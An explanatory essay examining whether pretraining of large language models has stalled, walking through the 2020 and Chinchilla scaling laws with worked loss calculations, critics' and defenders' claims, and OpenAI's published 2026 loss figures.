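# Whether scaling deep learning has stalled and whether reasoning models use symbolic search

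## The argument and the terms it uses

Large language models are the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Since 2020 their developers have improved them largely by scaling, which means using more computing power, data and adjustable numbers in the same basic kind of program, a neural network. Scaling is expensive. Fortune (2026) reported that Meta, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and other big data-center operators were expected to spend more than $700 billion in 2026.

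Some critics think much of that money is going to waste. The best known is Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and professor emeritus at New York University, who has argued for decades that neural networks alone will not produce reliable AI. The critics' case has three steps:

1. Scaling neural networks has stalled.
2. The recent gains come from reasoning models, which bring back the search and control of an older tradition, symbolic AI.
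3. Continued spending on scaling is therefore a sunk-cost error.

Marcus makes most parts of the argument, but in separate places. He has written about limits to scaling since 2022. The second step appears in his 2025 essay *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI*, whose title names two reasoning models. It appears again in Antithesis' *Gary Marcus in conversation with Will Wilson*, a 2026 interview in which he argues that AI companies have quietly adopted symbolic methods while telling the public that scaling is enough. Marcus (2025) wrote in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* that investors had put half a trillion dollars into "a misguided premise". A reader used the phrase "sunk costs" in a comment on a 2024 post by Marcus, expecting such costs to make the companies "double and triple down".

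### How developers build a language model

A neural network turns numbers into other numbers through a long series of simple additions and multiplications. The adjustable numbers in these calculations are its parameters. GPT-3, the OpenAI model that started the present dispute, had 175 billion of them. A training procedure sets the parameters by starting from random values and changing them a little at a time to improve the outputs.

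A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. In pretraining, the first and traditionally the largest stage of training, the model receives a passage and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters to raise the probability of the token that did come next, and repeats this over a very large body of text and code. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes. Gwern Branwen's *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020) gives a figure for GPT-3 that works out to about 3 × 10²³ operations.

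Later stages of training make the model more useful. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, each attempt is scored (for example, by a program that checks a mathematical answer), and training makes the better-scored attempts more likely. A reasoning model is a language model trained in this way to write out long reasoning before it answers. That written reasoning is called its chain of thought. IEEE Spectrum traces the underlying technique to a team at Google that had models work through problems step by step.

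Inference compute is the computation a finished model uses each time it answers. Every token requires another pass through the network, so a chain of thought of ten thousand tokens uses far more compute than a one-line reply. Developers can therefore scale at least three things: pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference. Progress on one is weak evidence about the others.

### Loss on one short sentence

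The standard measure of progress in pretraining is the loss, also called log-perplexity. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Suppose that each word is one token, that the model starts with "I", and that it gives the three remaining words these invented probabilities:

| Actual next token | Probability the model gave it | Negative natural logarithm |
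|---|---|---|
| really | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| like | 0.20 | 1.61 |
| chocolate | 0.02 | 3.91 |

The loss is the average of the last column, 2.84. Raising *e* to that power gives the perplexity, about 17, which means the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 17 equally likely tokens. If more training doubled the probability of "chocolate" to 0.04, its logarithm term would fall to 3.22 and the loss to 2.61. The loss would be zero if the model gave every correct token a probability of 1, but no model can do this on ordinary text because people's writing is not fully predictable.

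Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes this number as a common yardstick for AI developers in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He describes most other methods in the field as ways of harnessing the intelligence that comes from training a good predictor. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the score covers only pretraining and changes with the test text and how a model splits text into tokens. Another limitation is that loss measures prediction, and a model that predicts text better may or may not solve more problems.

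### Two traditions

Symbolic AI was the first of the two traditions to become influential. Its founders, among them Marvin Minsky and John McCarthy, thought of reasoning as a kind of algebra. A programmer represents things with symbols and writes rules for combining them, and the computer applies the rules exactly. This suits work in which order and precision matter. Browning and LeCun, in *What AI Can Tell Us About Intelligence*, give the example of (3−2)−1 and 3−(2−1), which contain the same symbols but have different answers. However, experts found it slow and costly to put what they knew into rules, and much of the world is too ambiguous for rules to cover.

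The neural-network tradition goes back to the 1940s and 1950s, when researchers such as Frank Rosenblatt proposed machines built from simple units that add up numbers and learn from examples. Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio revived it, and since 2012 it has dominated the field under the name deep learning. Spelling correction shows how it differs from the symbolic approach. A symbolic programmer writes rules about the mistakes people make, such as swapping two letters. With enough data, a program can instead learn from records of how users corrected themselves. Real spell-checkers tend to do both, and Marcus wants AI in general to combine the two approaches in what researchers call hybrid or neurosymbolic systems.

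### What would have to be true

The first premise is ambiguous unless it specifies which kind of scaling has stalled and what counts as a stall. Returns are diminishing when each equal gain requires more input than the last. Scaling has stalled when gains stop, or fall far below their earlier trend, while inputs keep growing. Diminishing returns alone do not make the premise true, and the premise supports the conclusion only if every kind of scaling that companies are paying for has stalled. In November 2024, Obsolete's *Is Deep Learning Actually Hitting a Wall?* already distinguished the claim that pretraining was levelling off from the much larger claim that deep learning was.

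Whether scaling appears to have stalled also depends on the date. Mowshowitz reads OpenAI's figures as showing little change in pretraining between GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-5.2 almost three years later, followed by a large improvement. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, find that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. *Small Models Think Better When They Reflect Polycontexturally* (2026) still assumes a plateau, and adds a fixed symbolic layer that determines what happens to each text the language model writes.

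That design is plainly neurosymbolic, because people wrote the part that makes the decisions. For the second premise to hold, reasoning models would have to resemble it in some important way and account for most of the recent gains. The resemblance is harder to establish, because a network may have learned to try a line of reasoning, notice a mistake and start again without anyone having programmed a search. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman distinguished fast, intuitive thinking (System 1) from slow, deliberate thinking (System 2). Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* likens extra inference compute to more System 2 thinking, whereas Marcus, in an interview with Communications of the ACM, gives the System 2 role to classical AI. *The Changing Role of Symbolic Methods in Artificial Intelligence*, a paper from July 2026, departs further from Marcus's view, arguing that AI relies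 less and less on explicit symbolic reasoning as learned models improve.

Even if both premises are true, the conclusion does not follow. A sunk cost is money already spent that no later decision can recover, and people commit the sunk-cost error when they carry on *because* they have spent it, although the next dollar would be better spent elsewhere. The third step therefore requires a comparison of future returns and evidence about why the spending continues. A company whose pretraining had stalled might still have good reason to buy chips for reinforcement learning or to serve paying customers. If the chips turned out to be a bad buy, the company might have misjudged demand. Marcus can make his case on future returns alone, without the sunk-cost charge. A reader quotes him asking whether society should put its next trillion dollars into language models or into hybrids, with little doubt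 about which he would choose.

### How the dispute began

OpenAI announced GPT-3 in May 2020. It was more than a hundred times larger than GPT-2, and although OpenAI had trained it only to predict the next token, it could translate, unscramble anagrams and do some arithmetic after seeing a few examples in its prompt. Gwern had expected the benefits of size to start fading at around 100 billion parameters, but the model's loss was still falling along the curves that Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI had measured on smaller models. He therefore argued for what he called the scaling hypothesis, that intelligence is what simple neural units and learning algorithms produce when they get varied enough experience at a large enough scale.

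A prediction about loss is only the first half of that idea. In the essay *larger language models may disappoint you*, a sceptic set out the enthusiasts' reasoning in steps, starting with the claim that loss will keep falling as compute and data grow. The sceptic doubted the later steps and predicted that bigger models would not be "smart" in any way that GPT-3 was not.

Marcus's *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, published in the magazine Nautilus in March 2022, gave the dispute its slogan. Marcus argued that predicting words is a poor substitute for understanding, and that the scaling laws are observations which might stop holding, as Moore's law arguably had. Deep learning, he wrote, was "perhaps already approaching a point of diminishing returns". He cited work at DeepMind in which larger models improved little on truthfulness, reasoning and common sense, and a Google paper that found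 bigger models more fluent but no more trustworthy. He also cited a 2021 contest at the dungeon game NetHack, where a purely symbolic program beat the best deep-learning entries three to one. He proposed hybrid AI as the remedy, and warned that tens of billions of dollars invested in self-driving cars might come to nothing if scaling failed. The essay therefore contained an early version of all three steps before anyone had released a reasoning model.

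The first replies were jokes. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote "Give me the confidence of a mediocre deep learning skeptic". LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, remarked that cars with AI driving assistance were not hitting walls either. A few months later, he and the philosopher Jacob Browning replied seriously. They wrote that critics had announced walls before and researchers had overcome each of them: training networks with several layers, finding enough data and computing power, and doing without hand-labeled examples. They described symbolic reasoning as the latest such wall. In their view, the real disagreement between the two camps was whether programmers must build symbol manipulation into a system or a network can learn it.

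Marcus replied in *Deep Learning Alone Isn't Getting Us To Human-Like AI* that past success is weak evidence about the next problem, and that he had never ruled out learning. "A learned hybrid is still a hybrid", he wrote. This definition is convenient for him, because if any network that learns to handle symbols counts as a hybrid, success supports his side whether the symbol handling is built in or learned. It is then hard to say what result would count against his side. The definition also weakens any case for moving money away from neural networks, since training a larger one might produce a learned hybrid.

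GPT-4 arrived in March 2023. Marcus later agreed that it was "vastly better" than GPT-3, so the title of his 2022 essay had failed as a forecast of an early halt. He renewed the claim in April 2024 in *Evidence that LLMs are reaching a point of diminishing returns*. He plotted scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and found big jumps from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and from GPT-3 to GPT-4, then only a small one to GPT-4 Turbo thirteen months later. He recognized that gains must shrink as scores approach 100%, so he added results from the New York Times word puzzle Connections, where models scored far below the maximum, and again found a modest gain. He also noted that several companies had matched GPT-4 and none had clearly passed it.

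The small gain from GPT-4 to GPT-4 Turbo was reasonable evidence of a slow year but much weaker evidence about scaling. It would show that scaling brought little improvement only if GPT-4 Turbo had been trained with much more compute, and OpenAI had not disclosed the training compute of either model.

By mid-2024 Marcus had made two claims of very different strength, that scaling alone would not produce general intelligence and that returns were already falling off. In *"Scale Is All You Need" is dead*, he later called the first his real target. He had not claimed that progress would end, and he objected when Browning and LeCun said he had. On the other side, Gwern had predicted that the curves would continue and that new abilities would arrive with them. Nando de Freitas of DeepMind went further, writing in May 2022 that "The Game is Over!" and that what remained was mostly making models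 bigger, safer and more efficient. LeCun belonged to neither camp. He defended deep learning, but he and Browning wrote that "you can't build human-like intelligence just by scaling up", and according to Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, he was still saying much the same when he left Meta.

When reports of disappointing new models appeared in November 2024, Marcus put the word "confirmed" in the headline of his next post. Gwern answered in a comment at Econlib that researchers had always known about the diminishing returns, had measured them, and had used those measurements to plan their models. He would count a slowdown as evidence against scaling only if results were worse than the known curves predict.

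## Scaling laws and diminishing returns

Gwern wanted to compare results with curves from two papers, OpenAI's from 2020 and DeepMind's from 2022. The curves describe only pretraining. Researchers call such curves scaling laws, but they are formulas fitted to experiments, and nobody has derived them from an accepted theory of how networks learn.

### The 2020 law

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained many models, from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens. They then measured the loss on text the models had not seen. The shape of the network, such as its depth relative to its width, made little difference. What mattered was the number of parameters, the amount of data and the amount of compute. For a model with *N* parameters and as much data and training as it could use, they found

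*L* = (8.8 × 10¹³ / *N*)^0.076

where *L* is the loss. This is a power law, which means that multiplying *N* by some factor always multiplies *L* by a matching factor. Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by 0.95. The curves for data and compute have the same form, with exponents of 0.095 and 0.050.

Diminishing returns are built into this formula. Each doubling of parameters cuts the remaining loss by 5%, so each one removes less loss than the last while adding twice as many parameters. Kaplan and colleagues wrote that because the relationships are power laws, "there are diminishing returns with increasing scale". Marcus's suggestion in 2022 that deep learning was nearing "a point of diminishing returns" fits the law badly, because under the law returns diminish from the first doubling.

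"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (2020) also predicted that its own curves would fail. Its recipe for using compute efficiently added data so slowly that, at some scale, the loss predicted from compute would be lower than the loss predicted to be possible with that much data. The two predictions conflicted beyond about 10,000 petaflop/s-days, or roughly 9 × 10²³ operations, only about three times the compute used to train GPT-3. The paper warned that the true figure could be ten times higher or lower.

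### The 2022 law

For *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained more than 400 models to find out how to divide a fixed compute budget between a larger model and more text. The 2020 advice for a tenfold increase in compute was to make the model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues found that this was wrong and that the two should grow equally, by a little over three times each.

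Much of the disagreement came from the schedule that shrinks the adjustments to a model's parameters over the course of training. Kaplan and colleagues used the same long schedule for all their models and estimated the effect of using less data from the loss partway through training. The adjustments were still large at those points, so training on less data looked worse than it would have with a schedule shortened to match.

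DeepMind tested the new recipe by training a model called Chinchilla with the same compute budget as its earlier model Gopher. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, while Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla scored higher than Gopher on a wide range of tests and, because it was smaller, took less compute to run.

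One of the paper's three methods was to fit a single formula to all the results:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*ᵃ + *B*/*D*ᵇ

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| *L* | Loss per token at the end of pretraining | |
| *N* | Number of parameters | |
| *D* | Number of training tokens | |
| *E* | Irreducible loss, which even a perfect predictor would have | 1.69 |
| *A*, *a* | How large the penalty for a limited model is, and how fast it shrinks as the model grows | 406.4, 0.34 |
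| *B*, *b* | The same for limited training data | 410.7, 0.28 |

Training a model with *N* parameters on *D* tokens takes about 6 × *N* × *D* operations. For each token, making a prediction takes one multiplication and one addition per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter.

### A worked example

For Chinchilla, the formula gives a penalty of 0.083 for limited size and 0.163 for limited data. Adding these to 1.69 gives a loss of about 1.94. The other two rows show the results when both size and data are 10 and 100 times larger.

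| Parameters | Tokens | Compute (operations) | Size penalty | Data penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 6 × 10²³ | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |
| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 6 × 10²⁵ | 0.038 | 0.086 | 1.81 |
| 7 trillion | 140 trillion | 6 × 10²⁷ | 0.017 | 0.045 | 1.75 |

The first hundredfold increase in compute lowers the loss by only about 6%, but it halves the reducible part, the portion above 1.69, from 0.25 to 0.12. The next hundredfold increase halves the reducible part again, which lowers the loss by only 0.06. A hundredfold increase is roughly one generation of models. *GPT 4.5*, a page of notes on the model, quotes OpenAI staff describing a convention in which each whole GPT number stands for a hundredfold increase in compute.

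If a developer followed this path exactly, its loss would fall by half as much with each generation as with the previous one. Every result would match the 2022 formula, but someone who plotted only the losses might conclude that scaling was failing.

### Later corrections

The constants published in 2022 were inaccurate. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues recovered the results of 240 training runs from the colors of the dots in a published chart and refitted the formula. The original fit described these results poorly, and its narrow margins of error would have required about 600,000 training runs. DeepMind's fitting program had stopped too early, and DeepMind's paper had also rounded an exponent of 0.2849 to 0.28, which matters when the number raised to that power is in the hundreds of billions.

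The new constants are *E* = 1.82, *A* = 482, *a* = 0.348, *B* = 2,085 and *b* = 0.366. The old fit implied using about 70 tokens per parameter, which contradicted both DeepMind's other two methods and the 20 it had used to train Chinchilla. The new fit gives about 20. In the worked example, the two losses become 1.97 and 1.89, so the first hundredfold step lowers the loss by 0.09 instead of 0.12. The general pattern is the same, but there is less room for improvement.

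Later work has mostly supported the practical advice while showing how uncertain the exact curve is. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) altered the original analysis in several ways and found that the guidance held. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a formula that combines features of the 2020 and 2022 laws. On one collection of training runs, its errors on the most distant predictions were about the same as the Chinchilla formula's when both were fitted to the full data (2.32 against 2.46), but far smaller when both were fitted to a limited selection (1.57 against 9.82). *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) connects this uncertainty to what statisticians call the Rashomon effect, in which quite different models explain the same data about equally well. A result slightly worse than one published curve predicts is therefore weak evidence that scaling has broken down.

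### Why a small fall in loss may matter

Loss is an average per token, so small differences add up over a passage. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) reports OpenAI's figures of about 0.91 for GPT-4 and about 0.76 for a later model that began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. The difference is 0.15 per token, or 15 over a hundred tokens. Since *e*¹⁵ is about 3.3 million, the later model assigns a typical 100-token passage about three million times the probability that GPT-4 did.

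Both figures are below the supposed minimum of 1.69 because they were measured on different text from the text used to estimate that minimum. OpenAI tests its models on its own code, and code is easier to predict than ordinary writing. Chinchilla needed about half as many bits per character for GitHub code as for ordinary web pages. Each body of text has its own irreducible loss, so only losses on the same text are comparable.

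Even a large improvement in prediction is not enough to determine what a model can now do. Suppose one token in a 100-token passage is the answer to a hard problem. If the model raises its probability for that token from 1% to 50%, the average loss falls by only 0.04, although the model has gone from almost never solving the problem to solving it half the time. The average loss would fall by the same amount if the probability of every correct token became 1.04 times as high, which might make no practical difference.

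Kaplan and colleagues raised this possibility in 2020. They compared loss to economic growth, which is smooth overall and doesn't reveal the particular inventions behind it. Nobody has since found a law that predicts particular abilities from loss. When OpenAI published its losses alongside the abilities that had appeared at each level, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked, in a post quoted by Mowshowitz, that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. An OpenAI employee quoted in *GPT 4.5* said that lower loss brings greater intelligence in "intangible, amazing, mysterious ways".

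Loss covers only pretraining, so it also misses whatever later training adds. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), the evaluation group METR hypothesizes that loss and capability can also diverge because models differ in how well they use several output tokens. This might explain why OpenAI's loss departed from its trend in 2026 while two capability indices, which combine results from many tests into one number, did not.

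### The scaling paradox

The philosopher Toby Ord thinks people should worry more about the scaling laws. In Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), he asks how AI progress can be so impressive when the returns to scaling are so poor. In the 2020 results, halving the loss from 6 to 3 took a million times the compute. If accuracy means one divided by the loss, compute has to grow as the twentieth power of accuracy. Computer scientists normally take even much slower growth as a sign that a method is impractical. The charts look encouraging partly because both axes are logarithmic, so a steep rise in compute appears as a straight line.

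Ord told 80,000 Hours that a "pretty bad scaling relationship" holds over many orders of magnitude. He thinks the scaling laws show little beyond predictability.

Ord's arithmetic is correct, but his conclusion depends on whether one tries to halve the total loss or only its reducible part. Under the 2022 formula, no amount of compute could halve Chinchilla's total loss of 1.94, because 1.69 of it reflects the unpredictability of the text. The reducible part halves with each hundredfold increase in compute, which is still a large increase but far less than a factor of a million. Ord also takes the Chinchilla curve's bend away from a power law as a sign of even worse scaling, but an irreducible loss would produce such a bend by itself as the model approached the best possible predictions.

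Ord himself gives the more important reply, which is that nobody pays for lower loss as such, and a model's value may rise much faster than its accuracy. A system slightly too unreliable for a job may be worth little, so a small improvement could add a great deal of value. Companies could also spend thousands of times more than the largest experiments of the time had cost. If so, spending a hundred times more for a 6% lower loss could be a good investment. This resolves the paradox in principle, but the dispute becomes one about markets, and it can't be settled with loss curves.

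### Four limits on pretraining

People who say that pretraining is reaching its limit may have any of four things in mind.

One is the power law itself. It makes each improvement more expensive than the last but never brings improvement to an end.

Irreducible loss limits how much a model can improve at predicting a given body of text, but nobody knows its exact value. The same DeepMind experiments gave 1.69 in the original fit and 1.82 in the corrected one. A model close to this limit would predict the text almost as well as anything could, so getting there would not mean that learning had failed. Kaplan and colleagues suggested that the distance above this minimum might be a more meaningful measure than the loss itself, and that even a small decrease in it could bring a significant gain in quality.

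A shortage of human text is a more practical problem. Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the usable stock of public human-written text was about 300 trillion tokens, and plausibly between 100 trillion and 1,000 trillion. They expected developers to use all of it between 2026 and 2032 if trends continued. The last row of the worked example needs 140 trillion tokens, and Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that a model with 10 trillion parameters would need 292 trillion. One or two more hundredfold steps would therefore exhaust the supply.

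Running out of text would slow progress without stopping it at once. If Chinchilla's developers had had a hundred times the compute but still only 1.4 trillion tokens, they could have spent it all on a larger model. The 2022 formula predicts that the loss would then have fallen to 1.87, rather than the 1.81 predicted with enough text, which is about half the gain. Developers can also reuse text, generate new text with models, or draw on images and video, but the formula offers little guidance on any of these. Hoffmann and colleagues limited their conclusions to models trained on each piece of text about once, although Chinchilla's own training went through Wikipedia more than three times.

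A developer may run out of money, chips or electricity even while the scaling law still holds. In early 2025 Ord cited an Epoch AI estimate that training compute was growing fourfold a year. At that rate, a hundredfold increase takes a little over three years. Whether the expense is worthwhile depends on revenue as well as the model's loss.

### How better methods act like extra compute

A developer can also reduce a model's loss without buying more chips. If a new training method reaches the same loss with a third of the operations, using it has the same effect as tripling the compute under the old method. Researchers multiply actual compute by this gain in efficiency to get effective compute.

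DeepMind achieved a lower loss with Chinchilla than with Gopher by dividing the same amount of compute differently between model size and training data. A model trained on Gopher's 300 billion tokens would have needed about eight times Gopher's compute to match Chinchilla's loss, according to the corrected scaling-law constants. The original constants imply that no model, however large, could have matched it on that much text.

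Better data may similarly help a model learn more from each token, for example when a developer removes repetitive or badly written pages. Besiroglu and colleagues cite work showing that the best ratio of training tokens to parameters depends on data quality and is lower for better text. Raschka expects some future gains in pretraining to come from choices about data, such as how much code to include.

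Ord used an estimate that algorithmic improvements cut the compute needed by a factor of about three each year. Combined with fourfold annual growth in actual compute, this makes effective compute grow twelvefold a year, so a hundredfold increase takes less than two years. He objects that such improvements do not change the shape of the scaling curve. They reduce the compute needed at every point on it, but the next improvement in quality still takes many times more compute than the last.

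This is a fair description of a single improvement, but a factor of three each year compounds to more than 200 in five years, so the "constant" can change a great deal if researchers keep finding improvements. The shape of the curve may change too. Hoffmann and colleagues urged researchers to look for ways to raise the exponents, which would make the penalties shrink faster as models and datasets grow.

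Effective compute combines the spending on scale that critics want companies to stop with research that the critics might welcome. A lower loss is therefore evidence of progress in pretraining, but it supports further spending on scale only to the extent that extra compute, rather than research, produced it.

### Telling diminishing returns from a stall

As with GPT-4 Turbo, the explanation for a disappointing model depends on how much compute went into it. The table applies to a hypothetical developer who starts from Chinchilla's loss of 1.94, keeps the same methods, and divides any new compute equally between a larger model and more text.

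| Growth in training compute | Expected loss | Observed loss | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 times | 1.81 | 1.81 | Diminishing returns, as the law predicts |
| 100 times | 1.81 | 1.91 | A stall in the law, or a failed training run |
| 2 times | 1.91 | 1.91 | The developer hardly scaled |

The last two cases produce the same loss but have opposite implications, because a large increase in compute yielded little improvement in one, while nobody has tried such an increase in the other.

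A fair test of whether a scaling law still holds must keep the test text and its tokens the same. The expected loss should come from a curve fitted to the developer's own smaller models, since published constants differ and are specific to particular datasets. Those smaller models should use current training methods. Otherwise, better algorithms could lower the larger model's loss enough to hide a failure of scaling. If the developer had to reuse text or could not get more, the curve should account for that before anyone concludes that the law has failed.

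Outsiders can rarely run this test, because the leading companies seldom disclose their training compute. OpenAI's chart from November 2026 shows loss by date, and Raschka would like to see the same results plotted against training operations. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining in the two years before its losses began to fall quickly. If that is right, those years belong in the last row of the table and are weak evidence about whether more compute would have helped.

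## Whether pretraining stalled

In November 2024, three news organizations reported within days of one another that AI companies were disappointed with their next generation of models. The Information's *OpenAI Shifts Strategy as Rate of 'GPT' AI Improvements Slows* described Orion, OpenAI's planned successor to GPT-4. Employees who had used Orion said it was better than earlier models, but that it improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Some doubted that it was reliably better at writing code. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic Are Struggling to Build More Advanced AI* reported that Google's next Gemini model was falling short of the company's hopes, and that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Opus had improved on the previous Opus by less than people expected given its size and cost. The third report, from Reuters, quoted one of OpenAI's founders saying much the same.

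These reports are the best evidence of a stall from that period, and they agree with one another. But the people quoted were comparing models with their hopes, and none of the reports included a loss or an amount of compute, so the disappointment could have come from ordinary diminishing returns. The reports also cited two practical causes, the growing scarcity of new high-quality text and repeated hardware failures during training runs that lasted for months. Altman replied on X that "there is no wall".

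### Sutskever's statements

Ilya Sutskever, the founder Reuters quoted, gave the claim much of its authority. He had been OpenAI's chief scientist while it built GPT-3 and GPT-4, and he was one of the earliest believers in scaling. The Reuters article *OpenAI and others seek new path to smarter AI as current methods hit limitations* reported his view that the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued. He called the 2010s "the age of scaling" and said everyone was now looking for the next thing.

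A month later he explained his reasoning at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. Computing power was still growing, he said, but the supply of text was not, because "we have but one internet". He compared data to fossil fuel and predicted that pretraining as people knew it would end. In November 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that 2020 to 2025 had been an age of scaling and that the field was going back to an age of research, "just with big computers". He expected a model trained at a hundred times the scale to be different but doubted it would transform everything.

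Of Sutskever's statements, only the remark to Reuters describes a plateau that had already happened. At NeurIPS he forecast a shortage of text, which Villalobos and colleagues had predicted would come between 2026 and 2032. His comments to Patel are about how much scaling is worth, and they could be true even if loss kept falling exactly as the curves predict. Sutskever had left OpenAI in May 2024 and founded Safe Superintelligence, a much smaller company that could not outspend OpenAI or Google, so he stood to benefit if ideas mattered more than size. But he had also seen years of OpenAI's unpublished results, which hardly anyone else in the public debate had.

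### GPT-4.5

OpenAI released Orion in February 2025 as GPT-4.5. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who had since left, wrote on X that he had waited two years for this release because it would show what a bigger pretraining run could do by itself. He explained that the half step in the version number implied roughly ten times more pretraining compute, and that OpenAI had not trained GPT-4.5 as a reasoning model. He found everything a little better, in ways that were hard to point to.

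OpenAI's own test results fit that description. GPT-4.5 scored 62.5% on SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge, against 38.2% for GPT-4o. On competition mathematics problems it scored 36.7%, against 9.3% for GPT-4o and 87.3% for o3-mini, a small reasoning model. It cost developers $75 per million input tokens, thirty times the price of GPT-4o. Altman warned users that it was a "giant, expensive model" that would not crush benchmarks. Marcus called it "a nothing burger". OpenAI withdrew it from its service for developers less than five months after release.

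At the time, nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether GPT-4.5 had fallen short of the scaling curve. The losses OpenAI published in November 2026 allow a rough check. On the company's test code, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91 and GPT-4.5 0.876. If the version numbers accurately reflect compute, each model used ten times as much as the one before. Under the 2022 scaling law, each step should then lower the loss by about 0.7 times as much as the previous step did. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 by 0.08, so GPT-4.5 should have improved on GPT-4 by about 0.056. It improved by 0.034, about 60% of the expected gain.

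This apparent shortfall rests on uncertain assumptions. The tenfold steps are a convention, not a measurement, and loss on OpenAI's code may follow a curve with different exponents. The losses may not even be in the same units. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz relays a concern that the published figures don't correct for the change. If the new tokenizer splits the same code into 3% fewer tokens, each token carries more information and is harder to predict. GPT-4's loss would then be 0.938 on the new scale, and GPT-4.5's improvement would be 0.062, slightly more than the law predicts. The figures therefore can't establish that GPT-4.5 missed the curve, and they are compatible with a disappointing product that predicted tokens about as well as its size implied.

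### OpenAI's loss curve

On 22 November 2026, Pachocki published the losses of 13 models. OpenAI had measured them all on the same sample of its internal code, which it had kept out of the training data. The values below for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 come from overfeed.news, and the others from *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article by the Chinese AI outlet 机器之心.

| Model | Date | Loss on OpenAI's code |
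|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | about 0.99 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 0.91 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 0.761 |
| Unreleased internal model | November 2026 | 0.732 |

Apart from GPT-4.5, the models that OpenAI released between March 2023 and the end of 2025 were barely better predictors than GPT-4. Mowshowitz concludes that OpenAI's progress in those years came almost entirely from the later stages of training, and he dates the renewed improvement in pretraining to GPT-5.3. Critics who said in 2024 and 2025 that OpenAI's pretraining had levelled off were therefore right about most of its products. Raschka says the chart confirms what he "kept saying last year", that pretraining was not plateauing. The 2026 models support his view, but GPT-4.5 is the only evidence for it in OpenAI's data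 from the year before.

Cotra and Denain of METR fitted two connected straight lines to the data, leaving out the internal model. The lines meet in February 2026. Before that date the loss falls by 0.022 a year, and afterwards by 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast. Other ways of fitting the trend give ratios from about four to ten, according to Techkoll.

The slower rate averages two very different periods. Nearly all of the decline in loss before 2026 came between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. From GPT-4 to o3, a little over two years, the loss fell by only 0.008, or about 0.004 a year. The loss therefore dropped sharply, stayed nearly flat for a long stretch, and then dropped sharply again, which looks more like an interrupted decline than a steady trend that suddenly steepened.

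Pachocki expects further transformative abilities when loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70. OpenAI's internal model has a loss of 0.732. If the rate METR measured after February lasts, OpenAI would reach 0.70 in about ten weeks, compared with almost a year and a half at the earlier average rate.

### Why OpenAI's loss fell faster in 2026

A simple explanation is that OpenAI stopped scaling its pretraining for a while and then caught up. gw thinks any other hypothesis must beat this one, and criticizes METR for leaving it out of its analysis. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model code-named Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Spud dates from about March 2026, very close to when METR's lines meet. gw thinks OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied two years of accumulated improvements, and then trained several larger models in quick succession on chips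 it had been unable to use well before. About five or six months separated Spud from the model behind GPT-6.2 Astra, which was enough time for another of the largest training runs, since outsiders usually estimate that these last three or four months.

The research firm SemiAnalysis wrote in *TPUv7: Google Takes a Swing at the King* (2025) that OpenAI had not completed a full-scale pretraining run for a widely used frontier model since GPT-4o. At launch, GPT-4o cost developers half as much as GPT-4 Turbo. OpenAI seems to have used its efficiency gains to make models cheaper, which would keep its loss curve flat even if its methods were improving. Mowshowitz thinks GPT-4.5 and the later GPT-5.5 have similar losses. If he is right, OpenAI reached that level of prediction in early 2025 but took until 2026 to offer it in its main line of models.

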